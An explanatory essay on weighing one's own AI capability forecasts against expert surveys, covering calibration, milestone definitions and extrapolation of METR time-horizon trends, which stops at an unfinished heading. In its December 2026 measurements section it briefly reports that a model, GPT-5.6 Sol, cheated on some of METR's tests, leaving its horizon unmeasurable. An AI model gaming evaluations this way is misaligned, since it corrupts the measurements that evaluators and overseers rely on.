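# How to weigh personal conviction against expert disagreement in AI capability forecasting

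## The problem and the ideas needed to follow it

AI capability forecasting means estimating which tasks AI systems will be able to do, and by when. Forecasters use measurements of existing systems, models of how computing power and research turn into ability, and surveys of experts. These methods often give similar answers about the next few months, but their longer-range answers can differ by decades, and someone who has followed the measurements closely may reach a firm view that most experts do not share. How far that person should move towards the experts' view is a version of an old philosophical question about disagreement, made harder here because nobody can yet check who is right.

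Ruth is an imaginary forecaster in early December 2026. For two years she has followed a chart from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. It shows each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR published a new version in November with Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), the best models now manage tasks of about a working week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Ruth extends the trend from 40 hours to about 400 after one year and about 4,000 after two, which is about two years of one person's work. She reasons that a system capable of such tasks could do nearly any desk job. She puts the chance of such a system by the end of 2028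 at 60%, although no test has shown this ability.

Then she looks up the experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a panel survey from spring 2026, in which the median expert expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly what Ruth has in mind, around 2050 if it comes this century. *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), a small group of full-time forecasters, gives a 35–65% chance of something at least as strong before 2028. Part of the gap may come from timing, since the panel answered six months before METR's November findings, but six months of news would have to move the panel's forecast by about twenty years to close it.

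### Probability, calibration and scores

Ruth's 60% is a degree of belief. It cannot be a frequency, because the year 2028 will happen only once. One way to make the number precise is through a bet. Ruth thinks 60 cents is a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if the system exists by 2028 and nothing if it does not.

Once a person has made many forecasts, we can compare her probabilities with how frequently the events happened. She is calibrated if about 60% of the events she gave a 60% chance happen, about 10% of those she gave a 10% chance, and so on. Calibration alone does not make her useful. Where it rains one day in five, a forecaster who gives a 20% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

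The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, depends on both calibration and how well the forecaster tells likely events from unlikely ones. It is the average, over all questions, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better. Suppose Ruth gave 90%, 70% and 20% to three events and only the first happened. Her squared errors are 0.01, 0.49 and 0.04, so her score is 0.18. Someone who answered 50% each time would have scored 0.25. Nearly all of Ruth's score comes from the event she gave 70%, which did not happen.

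Shading a forecast for effect gains nothing under this rule. If Ruth believes an event has probability q but reports p, she should expect a score of

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q),

which is lowest when p equals q. The remaining term, q(1 − q), is uncertainty that she cannot report away.

All of this requires resolved questions, meaning questions settled by a stated rule. There are none for AGI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, lists the lack of resolved forecasts for calibration among the field's main weaknesses. People instead rely on a forecaster's record on shorter-range questions, but it is far from obvious how well that record carries over to AGI.

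Log-odds make it easier to calculate how much a piece of evidence should change one's mind. The log-odds of a probability p is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), so 50% is 0, 60% is 0.41, 90% is 2.20 and 30% is −0.85. By Bayes' rule, an observation three times as likely if a claim is true as if it is false adds about 1.10 to the claim's log-odds, whatever the starting probability. That raises 50% to 75%, but 10% only to 25%. Extreme confidence requires a lot of evidence, since getting from 90% to 99% takes as much as getting from 50% to about 92%.

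### Scaling trends as evidence

A scaling trend is a regular rise in some measure of AI ability as computing power, research effort or time increases. METR's chart is one example, and steady doubling appears as a straight line because the vertical axis is logarithmic. The slope depends on which years the line is fitted to. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Ruth's figure of 3.6 months is about 110 days. If she had used 210 days, her 40 hours would have grown to roughly 130 in a year instead of 400.

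A trend line through past models is evidence about a model that nobody has built. One reason is that the causes of the trend (more computing power, better training methods, more researchers) seldom all stop at once, so a rise that has lasted through many doublings will probably last through the next. Another is that tasks overlap, and much of the work in a ten-hour programming job also comes up in five-hour jobs. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), a forecaster at METR, suggests that most projects that take many months are bundles of shorter tasks. If so, AI agents that could consistently do 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of any size. She doubts that this will fully work, because dividing up a project well can itself take months.

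Cotra's forecast illustrates the method. In January 2026 the best measured horizon was about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat under 20 hours by December. She allowed for a recent speed-up and guessed 24 hours, with 15 and 40 as her 20th and 80th percentiles. The trend correctly predicted growth but badly underestimated its speed. By early March METR's estimate for a newer model was already about 12 hours, and Cotra now expected more than 100 by the end of the year.

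The evidence is much thinner for the next step, from a horizon to Ruth's actual claim. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, call the time-horizon trend the best single piece of evidence on when AI will automate coding. To use it, they need to know what horizon would be enough. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of that threshold from three years of human work to one after a single model impressed him. By August, the same three forecasters conceded in their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that it is unclear what horizon corresponds to an AI that replaces a company's programmers, or whether any finite horizon does. Ruth's "a system that can do that can do nearly any job" is a larger guess of the same sort.

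### Measured, measurable soon, and without a test

A capability claim is a statement that AI systems can do a given kind of task, or will be able to by some date. How Ruth should respond to disagreement over such a claim depends a good deal on when anyone could settle it.

Some claims rest on measurements that already exist, like the claim that models complete week-long software tasks about half the time. People can still dispute how these measurements are made. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that human working time is an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. Tasks of 2 minutes and of 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so the jump from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than the jump from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. Long tasks are also scarce, and the 12-hour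 estimate that surprised Cotra had a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Ruth has little reason to count how many experts take each side on questions like these, because she can look at the data and the error bars herself.

Other claims can soon be checked against a measurement. In its spring survey, the Forecasting Research Institute also asked people to predict the longest horizon, at 80% success, that any model would reach by the end of 2026. The best figure when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median expert said 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster (a person with a proven record on short-term, mostly geopolitical questions) 3.5, and the median member of the public 3. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Someone who refuses to defer on a question like this risks little, because the answer will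 be on record within months.

Ruth's claim is untested, meaning that no existing measurement or event can yet settle it. The same is true of the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), which Lifland and colleagues define roughly as the point where a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers without AI. No company has faced that choice. The closest thing to a test covers only parts of the job. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. This is evidence against the ability existing today, but it is only loosely relevant to 2028, and it depends on the opinion of the staff who did the scoring. Conviction and expert opinion conflict most over untested claims, because there will be no outside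 evidence to correct either of them in time.

### Independent impression and all-things-considered belief

Ruth can give two honest answers when asked what she thinks. Her independent impression is what she would believe based on the evidence and arguments she has examined, leaving aside what other people believe. Her all-things-considered belief also counts their opinions as evidence. The EA Forum's *Independent impression*, a reference page on a discussion site, traces the idea to a blog comment by Rolf Nelson, who complained that there was no accepted term for a person's opinion before it takes other people's opinions into account. Hal Finney then discussed the point in a post on the same blog.

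Suppose Ruth's impression is that her system has a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2028. She thinks the chance is 70% if her argument from the trend is sound and 10% if it has a serious gap. Having gone over the argument many times, she puts the chance that it is sound at five in six, which gives 5/6 × 70% + 1/6 × 10% = 60%. She then learns that most of the surveyed experts, many of whom know the same chart, don't expect such a system for decades. She can't name the gap they see, but their disagreement is what she would expect if there were one, so she lowers the chance that her argument is sound to one in three. The same calculation now gives 30%.

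She holds both numbers sincerely. Her impression stays at 60% because the argument looks as good to her as it did before, and her estimate falls to 30% because she has learned that arguments that look good to her may be worse than they look. The fall to 30% depends on her confidence that the argument is sound dropping from five in six to one in three, which is correct only if this much disagreement is ten times as likely when her argument has a gap as when it is sound. That is a lot of trust to place in a panel, and someone who thinks the panel has barely looked at the trend would move much less.

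Reasons work differently from bare opinions. Tadepalli (2026) reports in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that people who expect slow progress commonly object that an AI that excels at AI research may still lack the data it needs to master other fields. If Ruth hears this objection and finds it convincing, her independent impression should fall, because she now sees the gap herself.

Keeping the two numbers apart also protects anyone who pools forecasts from counting the same opinion more than once. Say three people have impressions of 70%, 30% and 20%, which average 40%. If the second and third each move halfway towards the first before they report, their forecasts become 50% and 45%, and the average rises to 55%. Nobody has learned anything new about AI, but the first person's opinion now influences all three forecasts.

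### Who counts as an expert

Machine-learning researchers build and study the systems. They know which methods have stalled before and what benchmark scores fail to measure, though most work on one small part of the field and few make forecasts regularly. Staff at the leading companies know how unreleased models perform, how much computing power the next training run will get, and how much of the company's own research AI already does. Outsiders see little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was based on unusually deep access to the company, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Inside knowledge does not settle the forecast either. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained unsure what to make of it.

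Economists know how slowly firms tend to reorganise around a new technology and which parts of a job resist automation. This knowledge matters much more for claims about employment than for claims about what a model can do in a test. Superforecasters have practice putting numbers on uncertain events and a sense of how often dramatic change happens when predicted, but they usually have little technical knowledge of AI. Forecasting sites such as Metaculus draw on similar skills by pooling many people's estimates. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that Metaculus's February 2026 forecast gave an even chance of AGI by 2033, using a different definition from the panel's.

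Specialist AI forecasters such as Cotra, Kokotajlo and Lifland spend much of their time on these questions, and they know the trend data and its weak points better than anyone outside the companies. They are also few and read one another closely, so agreement among five of them is weaker evidence than agreement among five people who worked independently. They do not always agree. Lifland and colleagues think an SAR is likely in 2027, while Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the probability somewhat under 50%.

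Forecasts mostly do not differ by profession, despite these different kinds of knowledge. Ruth consulted the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose *Wave 2* (2025) respondents included 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists, 97 research staff at policy think tanks and 58 superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reports no systematic differences between the computer scientists, the economists, and the industry and policy professionals, and few between experts and superforecasters. The exception is the leaders of the frontier AI companies, who expect considerably more progress than the median expert. Much of the disagreement seems to be within the groups. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. Two machine-learning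 researchers who work together may well disagree more than the typical researcher and the typical economist do, so Ruth cannot settle her question by deciding which profession to trust.

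## Stating the claim so that it can be checked

Ruth claims that AI will be able to do nearly any desk job by the end of 2028, but she hasn't said how well the AI must do the job, how much it may cost, or whether anyone outside the company that built it must be able to use it. So two people could know everything about the AI systems of 2028 and still disagree about whether she was right.

### Different events under one name

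The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) cites a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every possible task, and 2116 for all human occupations becoming fully automatable. "Automatable" means only that machines could do the work, and an occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that outperform people at every task would make every occupation automatable more or less at once. Much of the 69-year gap therefore probably comes from how people react to the wording. Sarma and colleagues report that even with a single definition, the way a question is framed can shift the answers by 10 to 15 years. They attribute some of the gap to deployment, because they take full automation to require that the economy adopts the machines, but an occupation can be automatable before that happens.

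In other cases people are predicting different things. An ability may exist inside one company long before customers can use it, and customers may use it long before it affects wages or output. American factories had been adopting electricity for two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector. AI may spread faster (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months). Even so, a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. Mowshowitz notes that people also use "timelines" for more dramatic events, such as the point after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome.

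The term AGI makes claims even harder to check. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) cites a Google DeepMind scale that places current language models at its first level, "Emerging AGI". On that scale, what most people have meant by AGI corresponds to a higher level, "Competent AGI", which no public system has reached. Someone using the scale could answer both yes and no when asked whether today's models are AGI.

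### What to write down

A claim can be checked once it specifies the ability, the conditions, the date and who will judge the outcome. For example, in one of LEAP's spring questions, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when an AI model would first achieve 80% success on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more, as measured on METR's benchmark. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. METR's measurements will show which forecast was closest.

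People most often leave out the conditions. Ruth's chart uses a 50% success rate, but an employee who failed at half of her assignments would not keep her job, so Ruth needs to say how reliable the AI must be. She also needs a limit on cost, since an AI that costs a hundred times as much as a person could pass every test and replace nobody. Finally, she has to say whether she is comparing the AI with typical workers or the best in the world, and whether those people can use AI tools.

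Forecasters can also restate someone else's vague prediction so that it can be checked. Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* restates this in terms that events could prove true or false, gives the restated version a probability of about 6%, and describes what would have to happen before 2027 to make it likely. The piece gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, but complains that the company made no intermediate predictions that people could have checked.

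### The definitions in use

The table compares the definition of AGI that the Forecasting Research Institute gave its panel with three milestones from the AI Futures Project.

| Milestone | What the AI must be able to do | Limit on cost | Must be on sale? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI (LEAP) | Outperform the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | 5 times the cost of human labour | Yes |
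| Automated Coder (AC) | Do all of an AI company's coding, as productively as its human coders would without AI | 5% of the company's computing power | No |
| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | Qualify as an AC, and also choose and interpret experiments as well as a staff made up entirely of researchers as good as the company's best | A further 1% | No |
| Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | Match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks; specifically, be able to take over 95% of US remote jobs after three months' preparation | Half of US AI computing power must be enough for any tenth of those jobs | No |

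Under LEAP's question, AGI has arrived when more than half of the panel agree that it has. The other three milestones have no designated judge. In August, Lifland and colleagues described an AC as an AI for which the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. No company is likely to face that choice, so someone would have to guess which the leading company would choose.

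The same name can also mean different things in different forecasts. In AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, which accompanied a scenario that the same group published in 2025, a SAR had to do the best researcher's job 30 times faster, and cheaply enough for a company to run 30 times as many copies as it had researchers. The current version drops both requirements, so a SAR forecast from late 2026 has an easier target than one from early 2025. "AGI" in the group's own charts means TED-AI, while "superintelligence" (ASI) is a later milestone, at which AI's lead over the best humans is twice their lead over the median professional. Tadepalli, however, uses "superintelligence" for TED-AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of its own survey has a footnote that describes AGI as outperforming top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is a higher standard of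 skill than the 90th percentile and omits cost.

TED-AI is the closest of these to what Ruth had in mind. Her new claim is that by 31 December 2028 there will be an AI system, on sale or not, that could take over 95% of US remote jobs on the terms in the table. Three people she names now, one of them a sceptic, will decide whether she was right by looking at how the system does on a random sample of those jobs.

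### Which claims follow from which

If one event can't happen without another, it can't be more probable than the other by the same date. Every SAR is by definition an AC, so anyone who gives SAR by 2028 a higher probability than AC by 2028 has made a mistake. TED-AI nearly implies SAR, because AI research is cognitive work, although "virtually all" leaves room for exceptions and the two definitions set different limits on computing power. SAR doesn't imply TED-AI, because an AI could do all of a company's AI research and still be poor at legal work.

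An AI can be a TED-AI without being AGI in LEAP's sense, and the reverse is also possible. A TED-AI is not AGI by LEAP's definition if its developer does not release it, or if it costs ten times as much as human labour. An AI that meets LEAP's definition might still fail at a tenth of the tasks in every occupation, and then it could not completely take over any job.

So the panel's median of 2050 and the 35–65% chance that Lifland and colleagues give to TED-AI arriving before 2028 answer different questions, but the difference in wording probably explains little of the gap. LEAP's AGI only has to be on sale, so slow adoption, like the decades factories took to reorganise around electricity, would not delay it. A company with a TED-AI might hold it back for a while or need time to make it cheaper, but that is unlikely to take twenty years.

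Lifland and colleagues also assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, while LEAP's question has no such condition. Suppose Ruth thinks there is a 20% chance that governments or companies will hold AI back enough to rule out TED-AI before 2028. A 50% forecast that assumes no slowdown then becomes a 40% forecast overall (0.8 × 50%).

### Splitting the claim into steps

"Superintelligence by the end of 2028", taking superintelligence to mean TED-AI, combines several claims. One way to separate them is

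P(TED-AI) = P(AC) × P(SAR, given AC) × P(TED-AI, given SAR),

where each event must happen by the end of 2028. Strictly, the product is the chance that all three happen. If TED-AI might arrive without a SAR, the chance of that has to be added.

Ruth gives the three steps 94%, 80% and 80%, which multiply to her 60%. Her colleague Pavel gives 90%, 75% and 15%, which multiply to 10%. They can find where they disagree by swapping figures. With Ruth's figures for the first two steps, Pavel's total rises only from 10% to 11%. With her figure for the last step alone, it rises to 54%. Arguing about coding would therefore do little to bring their forecasts closer.

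It also matters whether anyone can test the step they disagree about. Progress towards an AC can already be measured roughly. In August, Lifland and colleagues reported Kokotajlo's best guess that AI was making programmers at the leading companies twice as fast, and that a speed-up of about 20 times would correspond to an AC. The evidence for the first number ranged from 1.04 times, the low end of a METR study, to 4 times in a survey of Anthropic's staff. Better measurements could soon narrow that range. The step to a SAR is partly measurable. In early results from P-Zero Research, which tests AI models' judgement about research, one model matched human experts on problems whose answers can be verified, but much of research doesn't consist of such problems. Ruth and Pavel disagree about the last step, which is untested. According to Tadepalli, people in the real dispute over 2027 disagree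 about the same step.

A single step may need to be split. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, modifies the AI Futures Project's model to separate two kinds of research judgement. The first is knowing which results from small experiments will hold up at full scale. The second is knowing whether a measure tracks what the researchers want, which is harder to teach an AI because there is no quick way to mark its answers. If both improve at the AI Futures Project's rate of three standard deviations per year of progress at the 2025 pace, the model predicts TED-AI in June 2027. If the second improves by only half a standard deviation, the date moves to February 2029. People who agree about everything else in the model could therefore still be 20 months apart.

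### Steps that depend on each other

Splitting a claim can also produce a badly wrong answer. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination, gave him an even chance at each, and put his overall chance at about 2%. Trump won the nomination. One surprise doesn't prove that 2% was wrong, but a candidate who clears the first three hurdles is evidently stronger than he looked, so his chance at the fourth should be better than even.

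The size of this error can be worked out in a simple case. Suppose AI progress is either easy or hard, with equal probability, and a claim needs four steps. Each step has a 90% chance of success if progress is easy and 30% if it is hard. Looked at separately, every step has a 60% chance, and multiplying four of those gives 13%. The correct answer is

½ × 0.9⁴ + ½ × 0.3⁴ ≈ 33%.

The product rule gives the same answer when each factor accounts for the earlier successes. The factors then rise from 60% to 75%, 84% and 88%, because each success makes it more likely that progress is easy.

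The AI Futures Project's simulations show a similar pattern. In 17% of all runs, AI research sped up sharply once AI had automated it, with each doubling of the pace taking less than about 70% as long as the one before. Among runs in which AI became a superhuman coder as early as 2027, 35% did. The group built part of that link into the model as an assumption, and Kokotajlo is not sure it is right. He suspects that if the first step comes late, the later ones could follow extremely fast, because so much computing power will have accumulated by then. Either way, the steps are not independent. Ruth's 80% for the last step should therefore assume that a SAR already exists and account for how much of 2028 is likely to be left by then.

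### Reading the panel's dates

LEAP's AGI forecast has two parts, which people often read as one. The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel will recognise AGI before 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute also reports a 25% chance of AGI by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, but these figures apply only if the panel does recognise AGI before 2100. To get the overall chance of AGI by each date, we have to multiply these figures by 80%.

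| By | If AGI comes before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

"Experts expect AGI by 2050" is therefore too strong, since the overall chance by then is only about 40%. That chance passes 50% between 2050 and 2065, or around 2057 if it rises evenly. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median of 2047, so their overall chance by 2047 is about 40% too.

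These figures are approximate because the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on the other. Suppose the first member of a three-person panel gives AGI a 95% chance of coming this century and, if it comes, a 60% chance of coming by 2039. The second says 80% and 10%, and the third 40% and 25%. The medians are 80% and 25%, which multiply to 20%. But the members' own overall chances of AGI by 2039 are 57%, 8% and 10%, so the true median is 10%. Multiplying the medians gives the exact answer if the experts fall in the same order on both questions, with those more confident that AGI will come also expecting it sooner. That seems roughly plausible for a real panel, but only the individual answers could confirm it.

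The wording of the question also matters, because a forecast of what a panel will say is not quite a forecast of the event. The Forecasting Research Institute reworded an earlier LEAP report after critics objected that it had presented one as the other. These corrections are small for Ruth's purposes. If the median expert gives AGI roughly a 20% chance by 2039, that expert must give it a lower chance by the end of 2028, while Ruth gives a similar system a 60% chance by then.

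## Forming your own forecast from scaling trends

Ruth made her forecast by extending a line on a chart. Doing this carefully takes six steps:

1. Choose a measure of AI ability that bears on the claim.
2. Put it on a scale where past progress is close to a straight line.
3. Choose which years to fit.
4. Extend the line to the date in the claim, with an interval around it.
5. Ask what drives the trend and when that could stop.
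6. Ask how the measure relates to the claim.

### What the time horizon measures

Ruth's measure is METR's time horizon. As *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt a large set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, the length is the average (geometric mean) time taken by the people who finished. Each AI model attempts every task six times, and METR fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to task length. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the model a 50% chance of success.

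The curve has a simple form. If H is the 50% horizon and t is the length of a task, then

log-odds of success = b × log₂(H/t),

so each doubling of the task's length lowers the log-odds by the same amount, b. An 80% chance of success has log-odds of 1.39, which puts the 80% horizon 1.39/b doublings below H. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. These are about 2.5 doublings apart, so b is about 0.57.

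With the same b, a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours has an 80% horizon of about 7 hours and a 99% horizon of about 9 minutes. The 99% figure is shaky. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks to measure them, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. But Ruth clearly can't hand an AI a 40-hour job without checking the work.

The horizon can be misread in other ways. It measures how hard a task is for people, and AI agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. METR times people who are new to the project, so a two-hour task is one a new hire could do in two hours. Someone who knows the code might need much less time. A thousand one-hour maths problems do not make a thousand-hour task, since a thousand people could do them at once.

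### A scale on which progress is straight

On METR's logarithmic axis, steady doubling is already a straight line. Scores out of 100% need different treatment because they can't keep doubling.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026), who writes about AI and belongs to the LEAP panel, reviewed his forecasts from 2025 and found that many had been too slow. He blames two mistakes. One was reading small early gains on a benchmark as small progress. If progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%, but he had treated it more like a rise from 10% to 12%.

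Suppose a benchmark score goes from 2% to 4% in six months. Someone who adds two points every six months will expect 16% three years later. Someone who instead extends the rise in log-odds, which was 0.71, will expect 75%. Todd forecast that AI would score 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard maths problems with known answers. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

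Lewis (2026) objects in *General capability* that AI ability, unlike temperature, has no scale with units of equal size. Benchmarks can rank models but can't show how much better one is than another, so it means little to say that AI is "improving exponentially". This is a good objection to many popular claims about AI, but it is less of a problem for someone who only wants to predict METR's next figure, because a trend line can predict a figure well even if nobody knows how much ability each doubling adds. Ruth runs into trouble later, when she uses that figure to predict what AI will do in an office.

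### Which years to fit

The historical doubling time of about seven months amounts to 3.3-fold growth a year. In early 2026 *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on METR's updated data, reported a doubling time of about four months for models from 2024 and 2025, and about three months for those from 2025 alone. These faster rates amount to roughly tenfold growth a year.

Todd's other mistake was to compromise between the two trends. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster one would last, so he often forecast something halfway between them, but the faster trend continued. Cotra's January forecast for 2026 was a similar compromise. By the end of 2025 Todd had corrected both mistakes, and his later forecasts were more accurate.

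Splitting the difference is reasonable when the evidence is thin, but the forecaster should notice when that changes. METR's first hint of a speed-up rested on only six models. Suppose one trend doubles every four months and the other every seven, and measured horizons typically scatter around their trend by half a doubling. After one month, the two trends predict nearly the same horizon. After a year, the faster trend predicts three doublings and the slower one predicts 1.7. If three doublings have happened, that result is about 27 times as likely on the faster trend, so someone who began with 50% on that trend should now be at 96%. Even at 50%, the halfway figure summarizes the forecaster's view poorly, because the result will probably be close to one trend or the other.

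But someone who chooses the starting year after seeing the data can nearly always find a stretch that looks fast, and charts with straight lines attract more attention. One safeguard is to check a measure that played no part in choosing that year. According to the same forum post, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines dozens of benchmarks, also began rising about twice as fast in early 2024.

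Another safeguard is to repeat the analysis with different assumptions. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people and for failed human attempts. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were less stable. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 either way. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, a bias that remains untested.

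### Working through the 80% horizon

When LEAP's spring survey opened on 20 April 2026, the best 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. A horizon that starts at h and doubles every T months will be h × 2^(m/T) after m months. The end of the year was 8.4 months away, so a seven-month doubling time gives 1.5 × 2^1.2, or 3.4 hours, and a four-month doubling time gives 1.5 × 2^2.1, or 6.4 hours. The table also includes projections that start from the 3 hours 6 minutes METR published for Mythos Preview on 8 May.

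| Starting point | Doubling time | End of 2026 | Reaches 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 hours on 20 April | 7 months | 3.4 hours | September 2027 |
| 1.5 hours on 20 April | 4 months | 6.4 hours | February 2027 |
| 3.1 hours on 8 May | 7 months | 6.7 hours | February 2027 |
| 3.1 hours on 8 May | 4 months | 12 hours | October 2026 |

Over so short a period, the starting point affects the forecast about as much as the slope does. One new model moved the slow forecast to where the fast one had been. Restarting the line from each new record will tend to make the forecast too high, because a record is more likely than an ordinary result to lie above the trend.

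In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert forecast a time horizon of 3.4 hours at the end of 2026, which matches the slow trend. But the median expert date for an eight-hour horizon was 2030, more than two years after the slow trend reaches it. Going from 3.4 hours to 8 takes only 1.2 doublings, so even if the eight-hour model arrives on the first day of 2030, the two answers imply a doubling time of about 29 months from 2027 onwards. The superforecasters' answers, 3.5 hours and 2028, imply between 10 and 20 months. Some panellists may have expected progress to stall, or doubted that METR would have enough long tasks to measure an eight-hour horizon. Others may not have checked whether their two answers were consistent.

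Todd's own forecast for the end of 2026 was about 6 hours, with a range of 5 to 9. In late October he thought it was on track.

### Measurements up to December 2026

METR's tests were becoming too easy by the spring. Cotra counted 19 software tasks in the set that would take a person more than eight hours, and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least once. METR had already enlarged the set in January from 170 tasks to 228, and increased the number of long ones from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). But The Decoder reported that only five tasks would take a person 16 hours or longer, and METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

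In June METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do, though it judged the model to be roughly on trend. Later that month METR (2026) produced three very different 50% horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had cheated on some of the tests. The horizon is 11.3 hours if the cheating attempts count as failures, more than 270 hours if they count as successes, and 71 hours if they are left out, with a 95% interval from 13 to 11,400 hours for that last estimate. METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement.

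By the autumn METR was relying on other evidence. METR (2026) judged Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, mainly because it did well at speeding up the training of a small language model and because of information from Anthropic. The November chart, which uses new and longer tasks, puts the best models at about a working week. That is three doublings in ten months from the five hours Cotra started with in January. It is near the top of her January range of 15 to 40 hours and well below the 100 hours she had come to expect by March. The new tasks make the comparison rough, but she may have overcorrected.

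Ruth can use the November figure to estimate today's 80% horizon. If the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons is the same as it was for GPT-5, a 50% horizon of 40 hours implies an 80% horizon of about 7 hours. But the ratio varies a lot. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* put Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at 14 hours and its 80% horizon at 1 hour. At that ratio, the estimate falls to about 3 hours, slightly less than METR had measured in May. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) converts scores on Epoch's index into horizons and gets a much higher figure, 26.7 hours for 1 September. Naam gives this as an example of what such conversions imply, and he thinks they exaggerate. Todd had made a similar conversion from Anthropic's version of the index and got about 6 hours for Mythos Preview, twice what METR then measured.

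Ruth settles on 7 hours and considers anything from 4 to 15 hours plausible. AI will therefore probably reach the eight-hour mark within a few months, if it hasn't already, whereas the median expert expected it in 2030.

### What drives the trend

A trend line doesn't show when the trend will end, so Ruth has to ask what is causing it. *METR Time Horizons* attributes much of the speed-up since 2024 to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. When companies used little computing power for this, they could increase the amount tenfold quite cheaply. Once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of their total computing power, it can grow only as fast as the total does. The post therefore forecast that the seven-month doubling time would return in 2026 or 2027. It also forecast that growth in computing power itself would slow after 2030,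 because further increases would cost trillions of dollars.

The slowdown had not appeared by November 2026, when the doubling time was still 3.6 months. The reasoning behind it may still be right even if the predicted date was wrong. If the fast trend lasts one more year and the slow one then returns, the 50% horizon rises from 40 hours to 400 in that year and to about 1,300 by the end of 2028, instead of the 4,000 Ruth originally forecast.

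The same chart can also have several explanations that lead to different forecasts. When Mythos Preview seemed to be ahead of trend, Todd listed four. The result could have been a fluke. Anthropic could have used an unusually large amount of computing power, which would bring later progress forward without making it faster. The model could have learnt general skills such as planning and correcting its own mistakes. Or AI could already have been speeding up Anthropic's research. Todd thought the first two most plausible, and neither is a reason to expect a steeper trend. The fourth has gained support since then, because Newsroom America reports that METR now thinks AI may be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic.

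### Could growth be faster than exponential?

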